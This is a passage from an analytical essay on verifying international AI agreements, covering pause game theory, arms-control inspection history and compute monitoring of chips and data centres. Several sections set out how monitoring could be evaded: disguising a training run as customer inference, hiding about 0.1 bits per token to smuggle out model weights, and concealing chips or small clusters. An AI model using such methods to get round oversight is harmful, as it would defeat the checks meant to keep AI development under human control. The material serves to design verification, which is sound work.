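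Companies would be less afraid of being left behind, but one might still want neuralese for its direct benefits. Suppose it made every chip 20% more productive. A company with a million chips would gain the equivalent of 200,000 more, while a competitor with 250,000 chips would gain the equivalent of 50,000. Bostrom describes the same incentive in mining, where a firm that owns ore that a new technique makes accessible can profit from the technique even if competitors are free to copy it. The company with the most chips would often have the most to gain from a published method, so Plan A would still need to ban neuralese if governments considered it too dangerous.

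Neuralese is also a favourable example for Plan A, because anyone reading the records would notice if a model's reasoning turned into gibberish. Much of the training data would stay closed, so companies could instead compete to improve their data, which would be harder for outsiders to see.

Rivals can share some information without publishing everything. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager analyse a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology. The bargain needs no outside enforcer, but when the prize for getting ahead is large, whether it prevents a race depends on the size of the gap between the rivals. The leader must also be able to choose what it shares, which total transparency would not allow.

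### Why a pause gets harder to police

Plan A includes a pause in frontier development from 2035 to 2040. During a pause, each country needs to know whether it would catch the other cheating in time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) argues that catching cheating in time gets harder every month if both countries keep adding chips.

Gan's main example is a three-year pause agreed between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop improving their models but continue safety research, and their compute doubles every six months. If the follower starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped. This is longer than its original lag because most of its progress had come from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

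If the follower waits a year before cheating, it has four times as much compute and needs only 8.6 months. If it waits two years, it needs 5.7 months. The visible gap between the countries hasn't changed, but the leader has less than half as long to respond.

Gan then asks whether monitoring would still be worth its cost. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if both race, which is what happens if a cheater is caught in time. Cheating stops being attractive when the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%, because a 68% chance of 3.2 and a 32% chance of 1.0 average about 2.5, the same as complying.

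The less time there is to catch a cheat, the more monitoring it takes to reach 32%. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. At the price Gan assumes, the agreement stops being worthwhile once a cheat could catch up in less than 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

| Version of the example | Shortest catch-up time that still allows a deal | Last month in which a deal works |
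|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| Follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research | 5.44 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | 31.8 |

Matching safety research helps because it makes cooperation less risky, and so more valuable. The second and third versions each change one thing in the main example, so their gains can't simply be added. In the third version, cooperation continues past month 31.8 because the three-year pause has only 4.2 months left by then, which is too short for a cheat to catch up before research restarts.

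These dates are illustrations, not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence and assumed that inspectors never raise false alarms. Small changes to the assumptions greatly affect the results. If the leader needs two months to restart its research after an alarm, the 18.9 months fall to 10.9. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible even at the start. Agreement is also impossible at the original cost if the follower has as much compute as the leader, because the follower could then close a six-month gap in 4.4 months.

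Deterrence in the model is also weaker than it sounds, because with a 32% chance of detection, 68% of any attempts to cheat would succeed. A government that saw successful cheating as an existential threat would want a higher chance of detection.

The threat to restart research is also less believable when the dangers are greater. The payoffs above assume milder dangers than the scenario Gan uses for the rest of the model, in which a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At those higher risks, the leader would at first prefer to stay paused even after catching a cheat, so its threat is not believable. It becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then works only until month 10.4.

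The general argument is more convincing than the dates. More chips let a secret project move faster, so a five-year pause would probably need much cheaper monitoring than in the main example. A quicker response couldn't help, because in the example the leader already restarts its research as soon as it catches the other country cheating. The pause would stop getting harder to sustain if both countries also stopped adding chips, but Gan takes the growth of compute as given.

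Total research transparency could lengthen or shorten this timeline. Public records might make cheating easier to detect, but publishing methods would help the follower catch up. Gan calculates that halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader would lengthen its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, so more openness would presumably shorten it. The model doesn't show which effect would be larger.

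### Labs and states in 2026

Armstrong and colleagues model a single race in which each competitor chooses its level of safety once. This describes today's AI companies poorly, because they release one model after another, study their rivals' products and change their plans. Fudenberg and Koh's account is more realistic in this respect, and its delay before a rival sees a new model corresponds to the gap between the models companies use internally and those they sell. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all expressed support for pacing. This suggests that they don't see a rival's success as a disaster, though such statements are easy to make.

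However, there are more than two serious developers. Armstrong and colleagues find that when capabilities are public, every extra team makes the race more dangerous. A deal among several companies would also be harder to maintain, because any one of them could break it.

The single race may become more realistic if AI systems take over most AI research and a lead of a few months starts to look permanent. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a similar change during the Manhattan Project. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and they spent heavily to get it first.

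Nobody has measured how reliably extra effort turns into a lead in the AI race. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype about rapid progress, partly because experts thought transformative AI was decades away, but that forecast is now out of date. If developers now believe that extra effort reliably produces a lead, the race may be closer to the conditions where publishing capabilities makes it more dangerous.

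The models fit states less well than companies, partly because they usually treat a country's capability as a single number that its rival either knows or doesn't. In practice, a government would know a lot about its rival's declared data centres and very little about any covert project, so even complete openness at the declared sites might not reassure it. States also have stronger reasons than companies to fear losing, which sharing algorithms would not remove.

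For states, it therefore matters whether they agree to slow down before they reveal their progress. If the United States and China had already agreed, seeing each other's most capable models would help each spot cheating in time to respond. If they revealed those models without an agreement and found they were nearly level, each would have a reason to cut back on safety before the other did.

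## What happened when rival states let each other inspect?

From 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile bases while still aiming nuclear missiles at each other. Enemies can therefore agree to mutual inspection, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle is inspection itself, because inspectors who learn whether a state is cheating may also learn how to attack it.

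### Too little inspection or too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could secretly arm and another wants to prevent it. The second state can offer better terms in their disputes if the first doesn't arm, or do something that also hurts itself, such as invading, imposing sanctions or building more weapons. The first state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to arm in secret. If its rival catches it arming, it loses the better terms.

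An arms control deal has to meet two conditions. The chance of catching a secret build-up must be high enough to deter cheating. It must be higher still if the state could arm quickly or if the new weapons would greatly change the balance of power. But the inspectors must not learn so much that their own government would gain more by using the information to attack or outbuild its rival than by keeping the deal.

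Suppose inspections deter cheating only if they have at least a 60% chance of detecting it. If the host can safely allow inspections with up to a 70% chance, the two states can agree on any level from 60% to 70%. If anything above 40% would reveal how to destroy the host's air defences, no level of inspection can deter cheating without exposing them. Both states then suffer an arms race or a war that a deal would have prevented.

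The model implies that distrust alone doesn't explain arms races. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would learn of cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by signing, and both sides would save money.

States can also skip inspections if their spies and satellites see enough. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. They failed to limit aircraft because factories could quickly switch from civilian planes to bombers, so inspectors would have had to look inside the factories. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how few war supplies it had, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The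 government feared that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

### Why Iraq turned inspectors away

Coe and Vaynman's most detailed case is Iraq between the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 American invasion. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed UN inspectors, and American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

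Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, offer another explanation. The United States was covertly helping Saddam Hussein's opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but a visit would also reveal how his guards protected him. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security. On tapes the Americans later captured, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

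Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. Their claim about inspections is better supported than their claim about the war, because a government already trying to overthrow Saddam might have found another reason to invade. Iraq had also earned some of the suspicion by hiding most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected. But the tapes are good evidence that a government may turn inspectors away even when it has no weapons to hide. A state that refused to open an AI data centre might be protecting its network defences rather than a secret training run.

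Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could help by reporting only whether a state is complying. But the UN inspection teams in Iraq were meant to be neutral, and the CIA infiltrated them.

### Five ways to inspect a rival

Some negotiators have managed to make inspections less revealing.

| Arrangement | What inspectors could see | What the host could hide | Scale | What became of it |
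|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Missile bases, the destruction of missiles, and what left one factory in each country | Designs of permitted missiles | 2,692 missiles destroyed by 1991 | Inspections ended on schedule in 2001; the United States left in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | The number of warheads on a chosen missile | The warheads themselves, under covers | Up to 18 inspections a year by each side | Inspections stopped in 2020; the treaty expired in 2026 |
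| Open Skies, 1992 | Members' territory from the air | Anything indoors, and details smaller than about 30 centimetres | More than 1,500 flights | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |
| Nuclear safeguards | Declared nuclear material and, since 1997, some undeclared sites | Commercial and military details unrelated to the check | Roughly 3,000 field visits a year | Still running |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Declared stockpiles and chemical plants | Unrelated equipment, papers and computer screens | About 240 visits to industrial plants in a normal year | Still running |

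The INF negotiations show how much the design of an inspection matters. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American radar and stealth technology, and decided they couldn't accept their own proposal. The final treaty put inspectors permanently at one missile factory in each country. At the Soviet factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the designs of permitted missiles.

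The Soviet leadership had also changed its mind. According to Coe and Vaynman, it had concluded that the military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Both sides signed knowing that a determined cheat could conceal some violations.

New START went further in letting inspectors check numbers without seeing secrets. Each side told the other how many warheads each missile carried, and inspectors could then pick one missile to check at short notice. The host could cover the re-entry vehicles, which carry the warheads, as long as inspectors could still count them, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The treaty allowed up to 18 inspections a year, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*. *New START expires*, from the news site buzb.uz, reports over 300 inspections in ten years and more than 25,000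 notifications about missiles, bombers and warheads.

The Open Skies Treaty came closest to mutual transparency. Any of its 34 members could fly unarmed planes over another's territory, and all members, even those without satellites, could obtain copies of the photographs. Russia restricted flights over its Kaliningrad region, and the United States restricted Russian flights in return. When the Trump administration announced in 2020 that the United States was leaving, it complained that Russia seemed to be using the images to plan strikes on infrastructure. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security can thus undermine a long-running arrangement.

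The nuclear and chemical regimes were weak in a different way, because inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. Before 1991, Iraq worked towards a bomb in undeclared buildings, some of them on a site that international inspectors visited regularly. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and test surfaces for traces of nuclear material. Such tests had already shown in 1992 that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. But North Korea refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites and went on to build nuclear weapons.

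Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one member state can demand an inspection anywhere in another. The host may use "managed access", which means covering equipment, logging off computers or letting inspectors choose rooms at random. If it withholds full access, it must try to settle the suspicion in some other way. No member demanded such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. By 2023, inspectors on routine visits had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining the convention. In 2018, months after inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stocks, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union.

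These cases suggest that inspectors are good at checking declarations and much worse at finding covert projects. In Iraq, defeat in war and a defector revealed what routine inspections had missed. An AI agreement would have the same problem, so it would need intelligence agencies and whistleblowers as well as inspectors.

The model's threat to end the deal also needs governments willing to act, and it is weaker if the watching state hesitates. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the United States stayed in the treaty for another five years. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the process.

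### After New START

New START's inspections had worked, but the treaty ended because relations between the United States and Russia broke down. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in verification but said it would keep to the treaty's limits on strategic nuclear arms, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*.

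In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, but without verification (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). The United States had not replied when the treaty expired on February 5, 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Six days later, Wolf (2026) reported that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did.

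On November 19, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that there were still no arms control negotiations with Russia or China.

Satellites can still count missile silos and submarines, so the informal limits have some value. But satellite images don't show how many warheads a missile carries. An AI agreement could also lose its inspectors when the two sides trusted each other least.

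### The protocol that the United States rejected

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned biological weapons but didn't provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme. After a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989, the United States and Britain pressed for access, and in 1992 they agreed with Russia on reciprocal visits.

A British minister told Parliament in 1999 that British and American officials had visited four Russian facilities under this agreement, in October 1993 and January 1994. David Franz, who took part in the process, said in an interview published by the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011) that the two sides haggled in Moscow over how many laboratories each could visit, how many inspectors could come and what the hosts could cover up. He thought the Americans had tried too hard to make the Russians confess,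 and that bringing more scientists would have helped both sides. Russia never opened its military laboratories, and the visits stopped.

From 1995, a larger group of countries negotiated a protocol to add checks to the convention. The chairman's 2001 compromise would have required governments to declare certain biological facilities, accept visits to some of them and allow investigations of suspected violations. On July 25, the American negotiator Donald Mahley announced that the United States would reject it, even with changes. The speech, published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), makes three main objections.

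**Inspections wouldn't catch cheats.** Almost any sizeable biological facility could do weapons work. The United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant facilities, and their number and locations kept changing. Chemical weapons, by contrast, need recognisable plants because their ingredients are toxic and corrosive, so an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. Mahley said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give useful, accurate or complete information.

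**Companies could lose trade secrets.** A plant's total capacity might reveal the size of the company's market, and the layout of its equipment might reveal how it produced efficiently. Firms could hide these details from inspectors, but they would have to hide so much that they might look guilty. A competitor could also make a false accusation, and the accused company might lose business before it could clear its name.

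**Inspections could expose defence work.** The United States had the largest declared programme for defending against biological weapons. Declaring all such work would expose sensitive information, but if governments could leave some of it out, a cheat could hide weapons research in the undeclared part.

Critics thought Washington had exaggerated the risks. The Institute for Policy Studies' *A Costly US Mistake on Germ Weapons* pointed out that every American ally supported the draft, including its protections for confidential information. It also reported that the chief American negotiator had admitted to Congress that some US agencies did biological work whose purpose could look ambiguous. Six weeks after Mahley's speech, journalists revealed secret American biodefence projects, one of which had built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment to see whether terrorists could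 do the same. The project supported Mahley's point that such factories are hard to detect, but it also gave the government a reason to avoid inspections even if they would work.

Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the negotiations would have failed even without the American rejection. Ward had been deputy head of the US delegation, so he had a reason to spread the blame, but he cites other countries' written proposals in detail. Russia wanted facilities holding less than a set quantity of germs to count as innocent, and at first wanted only the UN Security Council, where it has a veto, to authorise investigations. It later proposed excluding evidence from defectors, although a defector had exposed its own programme. Pakistan wanted a right to refuse investigations on grounds of national security. Every negotiating country had to agree, so countries suspected of cheating could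 help write the rules for detecting it.

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspections. A working group is due to send recommendations on compliance and verification, among other subjects, to a conference in 2027. After its August 2026 session, the group had five negotiating days left, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

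### What would be different about AI

Mahley's worries about secrets apply to AI almost unchanged. The size and timing of a training run could reveal a company's plans, much as a plant's capacity reveals a drug company's market. An AI company that heavily redacts a report only to protect a method may look reckless. Governments would also face the biodefence dilemma if they ran military AI in the same data centres as commercial models, since exempting military work would create a place to hide a banned project.

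His argument about numbers is much weaker for AI. As long as training a frontier model takes a large data centre, there will be few sites to inspect, as with battleships and unlike biology laboratories.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studied 24 military technologies and found that arms control almost never succeeded when outsiders couldn't easily distinguish military from civilian uses and the technology was so widespread that inspecting it would expose many other secrets. AI seems to meet both conditions, because the same chips can be used to train a banned model, answer customers' questions or plan a military operation. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but the technology has fewer uses, so states have found inspections less risky. An AI agreement would have a better chance if it limited something that inspectors could check in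 isolation, as they did at the Soviet missile factory. The next section looks at whether compute could be limited and checked this way.

Software is harder to count than weapons. Inspectors who watch a crew destroy a missile know there is one fewer, but they would learn very little from watching a company delete a model's weights, because someone may have kept a copy. Limits on existing models would therefore depend heavily on controlling the chips that can run them.

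Most of the secrets in AI belong to private companies, whereas the Soviet Union and the United States could open their own missile bases. Companies can accept inspectors. The main American chemical trade association supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because firms in countries that stayed out would have faced trade restrictions. But the American drug industry's association opposed routine visits under the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. AI companies may resist even more strongly, because their unpublished methods are a large part of their lead over competitors.

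The most serious difference from arms inspection is that an AI inspector could speed up a rival's work simply by understanding what she saw. Reading a lab's training code might teach her how to train a better model, whereas counting the warheads on a missile doesn't teach an inspector how to build a better one. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this lowers the amount of inspection that a host can safely allow. An equal exchange of visits would also favor the country that is behind, since it has more to learn.

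If countries shared all their AI research, inspectors would have little to steal, because the leading country would already have given its methods away. The United States and the Soviet Union reached the INF Treaty without giving each other their missile designs.

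## Can monitoring computing power replace wider openness?

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could check for banned missiles without learning how to build them. Some researchers want to limit AI in a similar way, by monitoring the chips that train and run models while leaving the research secret. Monitoring could show each government whether its rival was keeping to an agreed limit on compute, but not whether the limit was set at the right level. Monitoring also becomes harder as developers learn to build capable models with fewer chips.

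### Why monitor chips?

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, gives several reasons for monitoring computing power. Large-scale AI development needs big data centres, which are easier to notice than data or algorithms. Chips are physical objects, so a government can withhold them, whereas anyone who has a file can copy it. Officials can also count chips and measure how much work they can do.

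Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore record nearly every new AI chip before it reached a customer.

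According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A would require chip factories, their customers and the data centres that house the chips to register with the government and accept inspections. Customers would also need permission to resell chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing an agreement into three jobs: preventing monitored chips from being used to break the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. They compared eight proposals and found that most of the effort had gone into monitoring known chips. Two of the eight included no measures for finding undeclared ones.

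### Six ways to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how states could check one another. It describes six approaches and covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

| Approach | What it could detect | What it could reveal to inspectors | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Work that differs from what the company declared | Potentially everything the chip does, unless the analysis is confidential | Chips that both sides trust, which may mean replacing old ones |
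| Network taps | Data passing between chips that doesn't fit the declared work | Code, data or models, unless the analysis is confidential | Devices that both sides have vetted, and secure computers to analyse the data |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Computing that the declared work can't account for | Power use, plus the code and data needed to repeat samples of the work | Tamper-proof equipment and secure computers |
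| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation an employee knows about, including a hidden site | Whatever the employee reports | Protection for staff, even from their own government |
| Staff interviews | Lies and inconsistent accounts | Whatever staff disclose under questioning | Access to staff |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Possibly secrets unrelated to AI | Spies, intercepted communications or hacking |

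Baker and colleagues intend each approach, once fully developed, to verify compliance on its own, so that a cheat would have to defeat all six. The three that rely on people could start with relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against loyal staff. A cheat could probably evade the three that rely on hardware until engineers had solved a long list of problems.

### A training run disguised as customer service

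Suppose a company declares that it uses a cluster of 100,000 chips only to answer customers' requests, but secretly uses half the chips to train a banned model.

Chip records would show nothing wrong, because the company has changed what its chips do without moving them. Inspectors could match the serial numbers in the building with the factory's records and confirm that no chips were missing. Some chips could also prove roughly where they were by signing a message with a secret key, though anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

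Inspectors might have made the training difficult in advance by limiting how fast data could move between racks of chips. During ordinary training, chips keep exchanging updates to the model's weights, but racks need to send each other much less data to answer a question. At one byte per parameter, an update to a trillion-parameter model is one terabyte. A rack limited to ten megabytes a second would need about 28 hours to send it.

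MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits did distinguish training from inference. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence.) But researchers have designed training methods that compress updates and send them only occasionally, and a company using one would lose much less time.

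Network taps would give inspectors a record to check afterwards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway for all the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world. The gateway calculates a *hash* of each batch of data that passes through, which is a short code that changes if the data changes and that nobody can turn back into the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the company keeps the original records.

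Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because an optical splitter sends each side a copy of the signals. The company can check that the inspectors receive only hashes, and the inspectors can check that the hashes are genuine. The gateway also removes ways to send secret messages. It releases data on a fixed schedule, so the company can't send a code through the timing. It overwrites some technical fields with random numbers that both sides help to generate, so neither can choose them.

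Later the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the company has to produce the records behind them. If it has misreported 0.1% of its records, a sample of 3,200 will include at least one false record about 96% of the time, because the chance that every sampled record is accurate is 0.999^3,200, or about 4%. The inspectors need no more samples for a large data centre than for a small one.

However, Cankaya and colleagues' gateway is at the edge of the data centre and can't monitor what happens inside. The company could truthfully report every answer it sent to customers and never mention the training. To detect the training, inspectors would have to work out whether the declared answers accounted for all the computing the cluster could do.

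At the speed Cankaya and colleagues assume, 100,000 chips can produce 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) a second. If a company's records show only 100 million a second, half the capacity is unexplained. The company might say that those chips were idle, but a power meter would show that they weren't. It might invent customers to fill the gap, but fake answers that passed inspection would take as much computing as real ones. Its best remaining option might be to exaggerate how much computing each answer needed. Detecting this would require estimating how efficiently the cluster could have done its declared work, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

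The inspectors would also have to check that the answers came from the declared model. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes repeating a random sample of the work in a facility with no outside connections, so that inspectors would not need to see customers' conversations or the company's code. The same method could show whether a company was running only approved models.

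Repeating the work exactly is hard because computers round numbers, so doing the same sums in a different order can change the result slightly and lead a model to choose a different word. If inspectors tolerate small mismatches, a company can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that it could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At that rate, a busy cluster of 200,000 chips could send out 40 million hidden bits a second, enough to transmit a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes the chips give identical results every time could prevent most of this, and DeepSeek has published such software for a large commercial model.

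Finally, inspectors could interview the engineers separately about what the cluster did in a particular week. A false story is hard to keep consistent when dozens of people know the truth. But a company that let AI agents run most of the project might need only a few accomplices, who would have time to rehearse.

### What is ready?

Nobody has built the full gateway. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits a second, whereas a single cable at the edge of a large data centre typically carries 100,000. They note that existing devices clean up network traffic at that speed, and that stock exchanges use similar equipment to record trades. They expect a demonstration to cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

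Keeping the records would also be affordable. In the worst-case estimate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce 1,260 petabytes of output a year, enough to fill about 45,000 large hard drives. Storing it would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Real records would probably take up much less space, because the estimate includes 200 bytes of extra text for every token.

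Other pieces are further along. MIRI reports that the groups Ulyssean and Amodo have built prototype network taps, and that Amodo has also tested devices that limit data transfer speeds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Its ratings for five ways to monitor chips show the problem.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Main weakness |
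|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Deployable now | They miss companies that own their chips |
| Software that recognises training | Deployable now if the operator cooperates | Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work |
| Checks on cloud customers' identity | Near-term | A customer can split work among several providers |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough checks | It can't tell AI training from, say, a climate simulation |
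| Meters inside chips | Needs research | No working prototype exists |

The software for recognising training has been 95% accurate, but only when operators weren't trying to fool it. The meters inside chips would be more useful against a hostile state, but they are the least ready. One design divides a chip's security among 10,000 small blocks, each of which stops working when its authorised computing allowance runs out. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. H100s already contain counters that record how many operations they perform, but Nvidia designed these to find faults, and the chips' owners could tamper with them.

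Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop proper meters, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. If work began now, the chips would be widespread enough between 2032 and 2034. By then, chip manufacturing might involve more companies and countries, which would make inspections harder. Ansari suggests aiming for chips that reveal tampering rather than prevent it. Inspectors would treat a broken seal as evidence of cheating, as nuclear inspectors do.

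Devices outside the chips could arrive sooner. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford, uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It still finds that states could verify compliance with rules about AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including installing special verification hardware. Plan A's verification supplement gives a more optimistic estimate of one or two years for the necessary technology, according to Astral Codex Ten. Rodriguez and Cox give the plan's estimated cost as single-digit billions of dollars at first, plus 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre.

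I think devices outside the chips could plausibly be ready in a few years, because they use familiar parts and work with existing data centres. But no team of expert attackers has tried to defeat a complete system, so the schedules could easily slip. A treaty that began in 2027 would have to rely mainly on inspectors, power meters and people willing to talk.

### Chips that nobody declared

None of these devices helps with a data centre that inspectors don't know about, which is how Iraq's nuclear programme escaped routine inspections.

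Smugglers have already moved many AI chips past American export controls. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates that chips with the combined computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a central estimate of 660,000. In one case, prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of helping to divert $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

Public records show only part of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, used trade and procurement records to identify about $13.4 million in chips that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It also found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought as part of much larger contracts. American authorities have secretly tracked some shipments to see whether they ended up in China (Nusca, 2025).

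A treaty would make smuggling harder, since governments on both sides would inspect factories and buyers. But it would also give governments a reason to cheat, which they could do by hiding chips they had bought legally before the treaty began.

Koopmanschap and Barten calculate how well outsiders could find such chips. Public sources identify the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and researchers could probably trace many of the rest. That would leave about a million untraced, a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which relies partly on satellite images, covers only about 15% of the chips.

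Whether a satellite can spot a data centre depends mainly on how the centre is cooled. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with a rough calculation of how much training each site could do in ten months. The calculation assumes an H100 averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its maximum.

| Hidden H100s | Power | What might give the site away | Operations in ten months |
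|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Its size, power supply and cooling | 10^27 |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Tall cooling towers beside a fairly small building | 10^26 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Little, because hospitals and hotels use similar chillers | 10^25 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Almost nothing, because it fits in a 12-metre container | 10^24 |

One software tool for finding data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this was a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. But the results apply only when nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult.

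A covert project could also divide its chips among many small buildings. Training methods that need little communication make this more practical, because the sites can exchange occasional updates over ordinary networks. This is a good reason to track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding buildings. If inspectors accounted for all new chips, they would have to search thoroughly for old ones only once, when the treaty began.

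### Plan A's 10% estimate

Plan A assumes some chips would stay hidden. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects the United States and China to locate 98.5% of existing chips, using customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Researchers can locate far fewer with public information, but governments can demand private sales records and have spies.

In the comments under Mowshowitz's post about the plan, one of its authors put the chance that a covert project would reach "TED-AI" undetected before 2040 at around 10%. TED-AI stands for top-expert-dominating AI, which means a system at least as good as the best human experts at practically all mental work. The estimate rests on several assumptions:

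- The project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading labs had before the deal, even if its government had prepared skilfully to divert chips.
- It would have great difficulty secretly using the best legal AI models for its research, because monitors would check what those models were doing.
- It would have trouble staying hidden for years.

The second assumption requires monitors to watch how customers use models, and a later section discusses what that could mean for privacy.

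In one version of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has some 200 million, roughly half of them doing AI research. That is fewer than Epoch AI's central estimate of the number smuggled into China by 2025. A government that already controlled those smuggled chips might not need to divert any more. It would still have to leave them out of its own declaration and keep them secret for years despite inspectors, defectors and foreign spies.

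*Additional research for Plan A* describes the covert-project model as a current best guess and calls for more work on it. The AI Futures Project worries more about whether the deal will hold. The author who gave the 10% estimate also gave a roughly 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken in the same period, and *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* calls this the bigger and more underrated risk.

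A project with 500,000 H100s could do 10^26 operations in about six days. The 10% estimate therefore depends on dangerous AI needing far more computing than that, counting the experiments needed to learn how to build it.

### When smaller runs are enough

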